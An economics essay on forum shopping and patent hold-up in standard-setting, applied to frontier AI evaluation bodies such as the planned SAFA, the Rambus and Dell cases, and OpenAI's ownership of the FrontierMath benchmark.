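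The friendlier bodies required fewer concessions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, and the relationship remained after Chiao and colleagues controlled for the technologies involved. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Bodies with binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4, also compared with 1.6 for the rest. Only 9% of the bodies required free licences and 9% had binding dispute resolution, so the 0.6 and 0.4 averages each come from about five organisations.

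The theory also predicts that attractive proposals go to friendly bodies. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of the standards in each body's field as a proxy for attractiveness, reasoning that the main technical doubts in a mature field are settled. Bodies in more mature fields did tend to be friendlier to sponsors. This is weaker support than the first result, because a mature field can still produce a bad proposal.

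They also looked at whether standards bodies required sponsors to disclose relevant patents before adopting a standard. This requirement was more common where sponsors could charge a reasonable royalty and less common where licensing had to be free. This fits an extension of the model in which disclosure reassures users that they won't have to pay more later, although revealing a patent can also help the sponsor's competitors.

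The study includes only bodies that still existed when the researchers collected their data, so it may have missed bodies that closed because they were too lenient for anyone to trust. It also compares the rules of different bodies without observing which sponsors went to which body. Similar patterns could appear if, for example, companies founded new groups and wrote rules that suited themselves. A better test would follow individual proposals, including those that a body rejected.

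### When there are few bodies to choose from

The basic model assumes a sponsor can find a body with any *α* it likes. Lerner and Tirole find that when there are only a few bodies, the sponsor has to make more concessions than it wants to. Chiao and colleagues show that the link between friendliness and concessions can reverse.

In the example, suppose the sponsor of the weaker proposal can choose only between a friendly body with an *α* of 2 and a strict one with an *α* of 1.2. The friendly body has to require a concession of more than 0.2, because otherwise users would ignore its endorsement. The strict body already has users' trust and wants to attract the sponsor, so it asks for only about 0.07. Anyone comparing the two bodies' written demands would think the friendly one was tougher.

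The data are consistent with this. The average body in the sample shared its technical field with about 14 others. Chiao and colleagues split the sample at the median and found a much tighter relationship in the more crowded fields. In one comparison, three of the four components they tested were statistically significant among bodies with many competitors, while none were significant among bodies with few. Each half contained only about 30 organisations, so some of the difference may be noise.

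Frontier AI evaluation has few standards bodies, and most are new, so a long list of requirements is poor evidence that one of them is strict. Who controls a body's decisions and how often it rejects developers would be more informative.

### From a federally overseen body to SAFA

The clearest recent example of frontier developers choosing a forum began on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the US set up a standards body to assess frontier models before their release. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the funding, and participation would be voluntary at first.

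Developers had just seen what could happen without such a body. In June, the US government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established protocol. In the model's terms, the government was the audience that mattered, so a developer might reasonably accept a strict examiner if its approval made another freeze less likely. Hassabis also told Axios that developers would value the "frontier" label for its prestige.

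The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. These were personal endorsements of an idea, and in early September none of the largest AI companies had formally endorsed or opposed the regulator plan that the White House was by then considering, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

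The White House was also considering a lighter alternative. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, proposed a body like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film ratings system in the US. He argued that film ratings had prevented more intrusive government action. He also said that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported this approach, though Musk had called Hassabis's framework thoughtful weeks earlier.

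The federal plan, a draft executive order to create a public-private body, stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The fullest public account of these events is a Chinese-language article by 李 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

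On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

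According to 李, SAFA would have four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing, but the two organisations could easily duplicate each other's work.

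As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be only a plan. Some news aggregators have described it as formally launched, but reporting by major outlets doesn't support this. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that the companies were working together, and The Information reported that they hoped to launch it.

### Why Meta and others objected

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against a common examiner. In an August essay, he wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. He also argued that developers already have good reasons to be careful. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes Meta's position as each company taking responsibility for the safety of its own products.

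Delay has drawbacks, but The Next Web points out that no public analysis compares the drawbacks of a month's delay with its benefits. The argument about incentives is strongest for failures that hurt a developer's own customers, because they can leave, and weaker for harm to other people.

Zuckerberg's personal influence on the outcome is uncertain. The Next Web reports that Politico's sources disagree about his call with Trump in mid-August. A White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said that Zuckerberg asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, and that Trump had placed the call.

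Smaller developers objected for a different reason. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere disputed who should write the guardrails and whose interests they would protect, not whether they were needed. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission was also wary of developers who wanted an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new rules. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes the chairman as warning that this could look like "moat digging", meaning making it harder for others to compete.

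The reported plan partly supports this concern, but "cartel" overstates it. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face assessment in the first round, so SAFA wouldn't immediately burden them. But they might reasonably want a vote now, because they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, and by then the three founders would have written the first version.

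Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in July that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because breaking their rules had real consequences. Wheeler was discussing the Hassabis proposal, in which passing the test might eventually become compulsory. His objection applies more strongly to SAFA, which would begin without government backing. TechCentral also notes that Hassabis didn't explain how a US-based body would persuade Chinese developers to submit their models, and that countries that use frontier AI but don't build it would have no say.

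### What the model explains about SAFA

The 2026 proposals differ in how much weight (*α*) the examiner would probably give to developers' interests. Amodei's federal agency would probably have the lowest *α*, followed by Hassabis's federally overseen body. SAFA and a ratings scheme would give those interests more weight, but it is hard to say which of the two would be stricter without knowing their rules. Meta's approach would have no common body.

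Hassabis and Amodei both asked for government involvement, and the companies moved to self-regulation after the federal plan stalled, so the three founders did not simply choose the friendliest option. One explanation, from Lerner and Tirole's model, is that developers facing public distrust and a nervous government gain little from an examiner that nobody believes. The same behaviour is also consistent with a sincere fear of what the models could do, or with a wish to set rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The public statements are not enough to show which of these explanations is right.

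Chiao and colleagues' score for friendliness to sponsors gives a rough idea of how outsiders may see SAFA. SAFA would get one point for being a narrow interest group and another if only companies can join, which its organisers haven't decided. It would get a third for its age, though this tells us little because nearly every AI standards body was founded after 1995. If it got all three points out of a possible four, SAFA would be much friendlier to sponsors than the average body in the sample, even before counting its voting rule.

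If federal oversight would have lowered SAFA's *α*, then losing it should force the founders to offer larger concessions to be believed. There are some signs of this. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says that OpenAI made a similar commitment. The reported candidates for scientific adviser also included the founder of METR, whose reputation for independence could make SAFA more credible, although the organisers hadn't yet contacted everyone on their list. But the companies may not have been compensating for the lack of oversight, since Anthropic made its promise twelve days before The Information reported the new plan and may have wanted better evaluations anyway.

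### Which bodies compete and which fit together

SAFA would join several industry and non-profit bodies, which mostly standardise different things.

| Body | Who is behind it | What it standardises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Developers' practices for assessing and managing severe risks |
| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders; hosted by the Linux Foundation | Criteria for checking whether AI systems conform to existing standards |
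| AI Evaluator Forum | Independent evaluators, including METR | Conditions for outside evaluations, such as access, independence and transparency |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics | Shared benchmarks, with their tasks and scoring |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Incident reports, auditor accreditation and the fulfilment of safety commitments |

Two bodies compete if a developer can use one's approval in place of the other's. By this test, MLCommons faces little competition from the other bodies. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often chatbots give harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to self-harm, and MLCommons keeps the prompts for official tests secret. The benchmark competes with other benchmarks, but any of the other bodies could adopt it as part of a wider assessment.

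OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Appia is also meant to let organisations reuse evidence when different companies build the model, the infrastructure and the application. In principle, ISO could write a general requirement, Appia turn it into a checklist, MLCommons supply a test, and a SAFA-accredited auditor carry out the assessment.

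That arrangement would work only if the bodies accepted these roles. SAFA and Appia could instead each write their own criteria for a satisfactory assessment. OpenAI helped found Appia and is planning SAFA, so it has a reason to prevent this, but the two organisations' other founders may want different things.

The Frontier Model Forum overlaps with SAFA more directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum with Microsoft, and both organisations deal with developers' safety practices. The Forum mainly publishes guidance, whereas SAFA could take part directly in assessment. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

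A sharper conflict could arise between SAFA and the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions under which an outside evaluator should work. If SAFA accredited auditors who accepted less access or less freedom to publish than AEF-1 requires, a developer who disliked AEF-1 could hire one of them and still announce an accredited audit. SAFA could avoid this kind of forum shopping by making AEF-1 a condition of accreditation.

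Developers can take part in several standards bodies at once. OpenAI lists eight standards efforts it takes part in besides Appia, including the ISO/IEC committee on AI and a consortium led by NIST. Most of these cover subjects such as security or the origin of digital content, so they aren't rival certifiers. A large developer has the resources to join them all and decide later where to take a particular proposal. Membership is therefore weak evidence of which body a developer will follow when two disagree.

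### People who never chose the product

The users in the model decide for themselves whether to adopt, and they bear the consequences. But many of the dangers that frontier evaluations test for would fall on other people. If somebody uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the patients may never have used that system.

Suppose the stronger proposal in the example, with an *a* of −0.2, is an AI model, and outsiders lose 0.5 each time somebody adopts it. This loss cancels out the sponsor's profit, so society gains only if *a* + *b* is at least zero, which happens 40% of the time. The body with an *α* of 1.6 would endorse the model 80% of the time, so half of its endorsements would go to models that do more harm than good. Users would have no reason to stop trusting the body, because its endorsements would be just as useful to them as before.

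Users may even prefer the more dangerous model. A safeguard that stops a model from answering questions about toxic chemicals also frustrates some legitimate chemists, so protecting the public can lower the value of *c* for users. Competition for users' trust would give a certifier good reason to check that a model is reliable, but much less reason to check whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

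For the same reason, Lerner and Tirole's results on regulation don't apply here. They find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is very attractive. Both results depend on counting only the effects on the sponsor and the users. When outsiders bear some of the harm, private choices can be too lenient even if every user is well informed.

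The model fits better if the "user" is a government deciding whether to allow a release. A government can take outsiders into account, and its refusal would hurt the developer. Large business customers and insurers may be in between, because they could face claims from people an AI model harms.

### Developers who use no certifier

A sponsor in the model needs an endorsement only if users would otherwise refuse to adopt. In the example, the average value of *b* is zero, so users will adopt any proposal with an *a* of zero or more without an endorsement. Many AI models likewise need no endorsement, because people can try a chatbot within minutes and most don't ask whether anyone has certified it.

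This implies that the most popular models, which are often the most capable, have the least commercial need for outside approval. That would explain Meta's preference for looking after its own products, since it can offer its models in apps that people already use. Ordinary customers' demands are a weaker explanation for the leading developers' interest in a strict examiner, which is another reason to think that governments were their main audience. Emirates 24|7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, as saying that voluntary arrangements are "no substitute for hard law".

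An evaluator doesn't always need the developer's consent. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 a week after its release, when Moonshot AI could no longer choose a more lenient evaluator. But this approach works less well for tests that require private information or access to the model without safeguards, and the results come too late to affect the decision to release it.

The remaining problem is that the model assumes users know how friendly each certifier is. Suppose the sponsor of the weaker proposal finds a body with an *α* of 2, while users believe its *α* is 1.2. The sponsor's chance of endorsement rises from 60% to 80%. Users still adopt, but they lose an average of 0.2 each. If users noticed, they would eventually stop relying on the certifier, but when disasters are rare they have little chance to learn from experience.

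The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will probably have to choose an auditor before SAFA can accredit anyone. To judge how much such an audit is worth, outsiders would need to know who the auditor is, what access it had, who could stop it from publishing, and whether the company had dismissed an earlier auditor.

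## Hold-up by owners of what a protocol needs

A shared protocol usually depends on things that somebody owns or controls, such as a patented method, a set of secret questions or access to a model. Once others have committed to using such a thing, its owner may demand better terms than it could have obtained before, which is called *hold-up*. Organisations that fear hold-up may refuse to adopt a protocol even if they think it is the best one available.

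Most of the evidence on hold-up comes from patents in computing, where one dispute over memory chips lasted well over a decade. In AI evaluation, control over secret tests and access to models probably gives more leverage than patents do, and the remedies that standards bodies developed for patents don't cover tests or access well.

### How commitment raises the price

Suppose a committee is choosing a suite of cyber-attack tests. Suite A is worth 10 to each user. The best rival, suite B, is worth 9 and is free. Before anyone adopts A, its owner can charge at most 1, because at a higher price users would do better with B.

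The users adopt A, build software around it, train their staff and collect results for older models. Switching to B would now cost them 6, so B is worth only 9 − 6 = 3. A's owner can therefore charge up to 7, which also leaves users with 3. In general, the most the owner can charge is the suite's advantage over its rival plus the cost of switching. A has not improved, so the extra 6 comes entirely from the users' own investment.

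The owner may not get the full amount. If the two sides bargain equally well and split the gain from a deal, the price rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

Users who foresee this may avoid A, and if they expect to pay 7 for it, they will choose B, although B is slightly worse. If B also has an owner, the committee may not agree on anything. Users who had adopted B would have to pay 6 to switch to A, which would leave them with 4 even if A were free, so B's owner could charge up to 5. If each user's own test is worth 5 to it, keeping separate tests is better than paying the highest price for either suite. Users and A's owner, who sells nothing, are then worse off than if the users shared A at a price of 1. With equal bargaining power, users would expect to get 6.5 from A and would still prefer it to their own tests, so the deadlock depends on how much bargaining power they think the owner will have.

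An owner therefore has good reason to make a believable promise about price before anyone adopts its technology. Users and owners may disagree about how strong the promise should be, and each side can take its work to a standards body whose rules it prefers. This can produce two standards where one would have been enough.

### Injunctions and royalty stacking

Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, analysed a company whose product has many features, one of which may infringe a patent. As a benchmark, they use a royalty per unit of

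*θ* × *B* × *V*

where *V* is the value that the patented feature adds, *θ* is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed, and *B* is the share of the gains from a deal that the owner captures. If the feature is worth $1, the owner has a 40% chance in court and the two sides bargain equally well, the benchmark is $0.20.

The owner can get more if it can threaten an injunction, a court order that takes the whole product off the market. Suppose that the company makes $10 on each unit, that redesigning the product would cost $0.20 a unit, and that the company would lose 5% of its sales while it did so. After an injunction, a licence would save the company $1.65 a unit: $1 for the feature, $0.20 for the redesign and $0.45 in lost profit. The owner would get half of this. Because the owner has only a 40% chance of winning, the two sides settle in advance for about $0.33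 a unit.

If the feature is worth $0.10, the benchmark falls to $0.02, but the settlement falls only to about $0.16, eight times as much. Lemley and Shapiro find that overcharges are especially large for weak patents on minor features of profitable products. One of their real examples is the BlackBerry email service, whose maker settled a patent case for $612.5 million after a jury awarded about $33.5 million. The comparison overstates the overcharge somewhat, because the jury's award didn't cover the patent's remaining years.

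A reply, *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, objects that the model gives all the bargaining power to the patent owner. This seems to conflict with the formula, in which *B* can be anything from 0 to 1. The reply's other main objection is stronger. Weaker injunctions may also reduce the incentive to invent, and a model of a single negotiation leaves out this effect.

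*Royalty stacking* happens when one product needs licences from several owners. In Lemley and Shapiro's example, a product that sells for $40 and costs $10 to make uses ten patents, each adding $1 in value. Each owner could charge up to $3 before the company stopped production, which is fifteen times the benchmark of $0.20.

Separate owners can also charge so much that they reduce one another's earnings. Suppose that a protocol needs three test suites and that 12 − *p* evaluators will use it at a total price of *p*. A single owner of all three would charge 6, sell to 6 evaluators and earn 36. Three owners setting prices separately would each charge 3, for a total of 9. Only 3 evaluators would then use the protocol, and the owners would earn 27 between them. This happens because each owner ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price. The owners would earn more by licensing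 the suites together, but each would be tempted to leave and negotiate alone.

Some economists doubt that stacking leads to excessive royalties. *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties* argues that stacking tends to produce royalties at or below the best rate for society, and that the hold-up model's predictions fail where manufacturers or inventors compete with one another. The example above shows that stacking can reduce use of a protocol, but not that it usually does.

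### Dell and the VL-bus

In the early 1990s the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA) developed the VL-bus, a design for moving data between a computer's processor and devices such as its display. VESA asked its members to certify whether any of their patents conflicted with the design. Dell certified that none did, and VESA adopted the standard in August 1992. According to Chiao and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with the VL-bus before Dell began telling them they were violating a patent it had obtained in 1991.

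The complaint in the FTC's *Dell Computer Corporation* alleged that some manufacturers delayed using the standard until the patent question was settled, and that companies became less willing to take part in standard-setting. Dell never admitted these allegations, but they match what the theory predicts.

Dell settled, and the FTC approved the final order in 1996 by four votes to one. The order barred Dell from enforcing the patent against anyone using the VL-bus. For ten years, it also barred Dell from enforcing a patent against users of any other standard if Dell had intentionally failed to disclose that patent when the standards body asked about it in writing.

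The FTC stressed that its decision was narrow. The decision relied on evidence that VESA would have chosen a non-proprietary design if it had known about the patent, and it did not create a general duty to search for patents. The dissenting commissioner, Mary Azcuenaga, objected that the complaint did not allege that Dell had knowingly misled VESA or gained market power.

### Rambus and memory chips

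Rambus develops and licenses computer memory technology. In February 1992 it joined JEDEC, an industry body that was working on a memory standard called SDRAM. JEDEC approved SDRAM in 1993. In its withdrawal letter of June 1996, Rambus wrote that its licensing terms might not be consistent with those of standards bodies. JEDEC approved SDRAM's successor, DDR SDRAM, in 1999. From that year, Rambus told manufacturers that they needed licences for four technologies in the two standards. 90% of memory production came to follow these standards.

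The FTC filed a complaint in 2002 alleging that Rambus had deceived JEDEC by concealing its patent interests. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2004, and the FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2006. In 2007 they limited Rambus's royalties to 0.5% on DDR SDRAM and 0.25% on SDRAM. The FTC explained that the SDRAM rate was lower because SDRAM used only two of the four technologies. After three years the royalties would fall to zero.

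The commissioners based these rates on what they thought manufacturers would have negotiated before JEDEC committed to the standards, which corresponds to the price before adoption in the earlier example. Lemley and Shapiro report that Rambus charged 3.5% for patents that covered industry standards and 0.75% for patents that did not. If these figures are right, commitment raised the price several times over. But the FTC was estimating the result of a negotiation that never took place, and the two groups of patents may have differed in value.

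In *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FTC's orders. The FTC had found that if Rambus had been open about its patents, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or chosen the same ones and demanded reasonable licensing terms. The FTC couldn't say which was more likely. The court was willing to assume that deception which kept out other technologies would harm competition. But if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technologies anyway, the deception only helped Rambus charge more, which US monopoly law doesn't prohibit by itself.

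This reasoning leaves a large gap. Users in the earlier example would choose suite A even with full information, because it is the better suite. An owner who deceived them about its price could therefore take most of its value without reducing competition as the court defines it.

The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The written policy mentioned patents and pending applications, but the FTC's case appeared to rely on a duty to disclose planned changes to applications. The evidence for this duty was testimony from former participants, whose memories differed. Before this ruling, Chiao and colleagues wrote that Rambus had clearly violated the spirit of the policy by rewriting its patent claims to cover features it had learned about at JEDEC meetings. Both views can be right, because Rambus could have exploited a vague policy without breaking it.

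The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2009, and the FTC closed its investigation. The European Commission had been concerned that Rambus was claiming abusive royalties, and it accepted a legally binding cap on them (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2009). For five years, Rambus would charge qualifying licensees nothing for the two older kinds of memory and at most 1.5% for newer kinds (Rambus, 2009). The Commission made no finding of liability and imposed no fine.

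Manufacturers fought Rambus in court for several more years. SK Hynix agreed to a five-year licence in June 2013 (McAfee, *Rambus, Hynix Ink $240M Deal Ending Patent Saga*, 2013). Six months later Micron agreed to pay up to $280 million over seven years (Rambus, *Agreement settles all outstanding disputes*, 2013), fourteen years after Rambus's first demands.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

If a standards body requires its members to disclose relevant patents, they can compare technologies while they are still free to choose. But disclosure doesn't set a price for licenses, and it only works if the rules state clearly what members must disclose and when, which JEDEC's rules did not. A large company may also not know which of its thousands of patents would be infringed by using a draft standard, and the body has no power over patent owners who aren't members.

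Many bodies therefore ask owners for a FRAND commitment, a promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Its main weakness is that people can disagree about what is reasonable. In the earlier example, the owner of suite A could argue for 3.5 because the suite saves its users much more than that, while users could argue for 0.5. In 2015 the IEEE tried to resolve this with new rules. According to the essay *Rescuing Antitrust’s Role in Patent Holdup*, they excluded from the royalty any value that a patent gains from being in the standard, and mostly ruled out injunctions. Excluding that value would bring the highest price in the example back down to 1. The rules also make the IEEE less attractive to patent owners, who may take their technology to another body.

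**Royalty-free licensing**, which the USB and Bluetooth standards use, avoids arguments about price. It suits companies that profit from selling products, but a company like Rambus, which depends on royalties, has little reason to contribute. An independent evaluator that has spent years writing secret tests would be in a similar position unless it could earn enough from running them.

The fourth remedy is to fix the terms in advance. VITA, another computer standards association, requires its members to declare the highest royalty they will charge. This deals with hold-up directly, but owners must name a price before they know how valuable the standard will be, and somebody has to enforce the promise years later.

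A dispute over Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks, showed this weakness. Mondaq's *FTC Invokes Novel Theories in Standard Setting Case* describes how National Semiconductor promised an IEEE working group that, if it adopted the company's technology, anyone could license it for a single payment of $1,000. The IEEE adopted it, and manufacturers built it into hundreds of millions of devices. A later owner of the patents, N-Data, refused to honour the promise. CCBJ (2008) reports that the FTC took action in January 2008 and found that N-Data had violated the FTC Act even if it had not broken antitrust law. The promise held only because a government agency intervened. The exact price also helped, because it left much less to argue about than JEDEC's rules did.

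### How common is hold-up?

Economists have argued for two decades about whether patent hold-up is widespread or limited to a few memorable lawsuits. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015) tested this with price data in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*. They reasoned that if patent owners were holding up manufacturers, products that rely heavily on patented standards should improve more slowly and stay more expensive than similar products that don't.

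They compared quality-adjusted prices for phones, computers, televisions and audio equipment with those for products such as cars, which involve many patents but depend less on shared standards. Most of the data covered 1997 to 2013. Prices of the products that relied on standards fell fastest in the US economy. Prices rose in electricity distribution, which they used as a textbook case of hold-up.

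Shapiro and Lemley point out a serious weakness in this comparison in a later article, which *Rescuing Antitrust’s Role in Patent Holdup* summarises. If phone prices fell by 20% a year but would have fallen by 25% without hold-up, they would still have fallen much faster than car prices, and the comparison would miss the hold-up. Shapiro and Lemley add that drug prices have risen much faster than car prices, which doesn't prove that drug makers suffer from patent hold-up.

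Galetovic and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared products that rely on standards with other digital products whose chips improve at a similar pace, and again the products that rely on standards became cheaper faster. Their best test uses *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 US Supreme Court decision that made injunctions harder to get. If injunctions had been giving patent owners too much power, then after the decision prices should have fallen faster for products that rely on standards, relative to other products. Galetovic and colleagues found no sign of this.

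The result counts against large and widespread hold-up. It is weaker evidence against moderate hold-up, because a study of a limited number of industries can easily miss a small effect. Many owners of patents in standards had made FRAND promises, so the decision may have changed their bargaining power less than that of other owners.

Shapiro and Lemley's broader reply is that companies go to great lengths to avoid hold-up, so observed cases account for only a small part of its cost. They regard the near-universal use of FRAND commitments as evidence that companies take the threat seriously. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since both frequent and rare hold-up would support it. It would be more informative to compare standards that differ in the strength of their licensing rules but are otherwise similar.

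Other critics think users often have more bargaining power than patent owners. In *hold-out*, a manufacturer uses a patented technology and refuses to pay until a court forces it to. Suppose a fair licence costs 1, and the owner has a 40% chance of suing successfully and being awarded that amount. A user who refuses to pay expects to lose only 0.4, plus its legal costs. The owner may never sue if suing costs more than it can expect to win. Compass Lexecon (2022), an economics consultancy, also notes that manufacturers have invested heavily in standardised technologies, which would be odd if they expected patent owners to take the returns.

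Shapiro and Lemley reject the idea of hold-out. They argue that the patent owner has the law on its side and can shut down the user's product, and that manufacturers often develop a technology themselves without knowing it is patented. The first argument is weaker where courts rarely grant injunctions, a policy Shapiro and Lemley have supported. Hold-up and hold-out can probably both occur, depending on the courts, the strength of the patent and how much each side can spend on lawyers.

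Companies with a stake in the outcome have paid for much of this research. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded Lemley and Shapiro's 2007 article, and Micron was one of the manufacturers that Rambus had sued. Shapiro and Lemley say that Qualcomm and other patent owners funded most of the papers that dispute hold-up. Fear of hold-up can be enough to stop a committee from adopting a protocol, so the true frequency of hold-up may matter less than what the committee's members expect.

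### What an AI evaluation depends on

An AI safety protocol can depend on at least five things that somebody might withhold or charge more for.

| What the protocol needs | Who controls it | What users can do if the terms get worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patented testing method | The patent owner | Change the method or challenge the patent |
| A public benchmark | The copyright owner, through a licence | Keep using their copy if the licence allows it, or write new questions |
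| A held-out test | Whoever keeps the questions | Build another test and lose comparability with earlier results |
| Know-how | Experienced evaluators | Train other people |
| Access to the model | The developer | Very little, unless the weights are open or the law requires access |

**Patents** are the best-studied of these but may be the least important. There is no well-known case of a patent owner holding up an AI safety evaluation. US and European law restricts patents on abstract ideas and mathematical methods, so many ways of prompting or scoring a model are hard to patent. Evaluators can also usually change a method more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a chip. But the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because licensing terms are often confidential and patent disputes can take a long time to surface. Rambus's founders filed their main application nine years before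 the company made its first demands.

Copyright protects the wording of a benchmark's questions and code, but not the idea of testing a particular ability, so a competitor can write its own questions on the same subject. This limits what the owner can charge, though scores on the new questions won't be comparable with scores on the old ones. Open licences also protect users, since an owner generally can't withdraw a permanent licence from people who already have a copy.

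The owner of a held-out test has more control than the owner of a published one, because users never get a copy. The owner can raise the price, refuse to test a particular company's models or stop running the test. Scale AI could gain this power if a regulator made its private chemistry benchmark, DualChem, compulsory. A government that pays for a held-out test can avoid the problem by specifying in the contract who may use it and at what price. A standards body could also build its own held-out tests.

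The speed of AI progress also limits hold-up. If a test will become too easy within a year, users will soon have to replace it anyway, so switching early costs them little. In the earlier example, a switching cost of 1 instead of 6 would reduce the highest price from 7 to 2. By contrast, memory makers used the same few standards for many years.

Know-how matters because a written protocol rarely contains everything needed to run a test, as the institutes that tested Llama 3.1 found. An evaluator whose staff know how to run a difficult agent test could charge a lot for help with it. This advantage is probably the easiest to lose, since staff change jobs and other evaluators learn from published work.

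### Who owns FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over the ownership of an AI benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a safety benchmark could easily have the same ownership structure.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

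The agreement also barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch announced the partnership some weeks after the benchmark became public. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details, and Epoch has since said that it should have been more open with them.

Epoch planned a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own these problems and see them in advance. This objection is reasonable because, although withholding solutions stops a developer from training directly on the answers, its staff or its models could try to solve the problems themselves. A set of 50 problems also gives imprecise results. If a model solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 36% to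 64%.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. In a discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. But outsiders can't easily check or enforce such an agreement, and doubts about the benchmark lasted. In January 2026, Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, still told readers that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

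FrontierMath shows how hold-up could arise, though it isn't a case of it. OpenAI obtained its rights at the start, in return for funding, and there is no sign that it later demanded better terms. But if a regulator required a FrontierMath score, any institute that wanted to run the test itself would need written permission from OpenAI, whose models it might be assessing. OpenAI's competitors would have to accept a test that OpenAI could study and they could not. They would have good reason to support a different benchmark, even if they thought FrontierMath was better.

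### What standards bodies' policies cover

ISO and IEC share a patent policy with ITU. The owner of a patent that a draft standard needs can offer free licences, offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse to license it. If the owner refuses, the committee has to write the standard without the patented technology. The organisations leave the licence terms, including what counts as "reasonable", to the owner and the users.

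The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Appia Foundation, lets its projects choose their own terms. Many use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the software for free and includes a licence to the contributors' patents on what they contributed. A user who sues over patents in the software loses that patent licence. Apache 2.0 protects users more strongly than a FRAND promise does, but it doesn't bind patent owners who never contributed.

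MLCommons releases the code for many of its benchmarks under the same licence. Its leverage comes from AILuminate's secret prompts, because nobody can reproduce an official AILuminate score without its cooperation. Comparing the three organisations' patent terms would not reveal this leverage.

Copyright can also restrict who reads a standard, since ISO and the national members of CEN and CENELEC sell many of their documents. In March 2024 the EU's highest court limited this practice in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profits had asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, on subjects such as toy safety. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests to support EU legislation, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The court held that these standards are therefore part of EU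 law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

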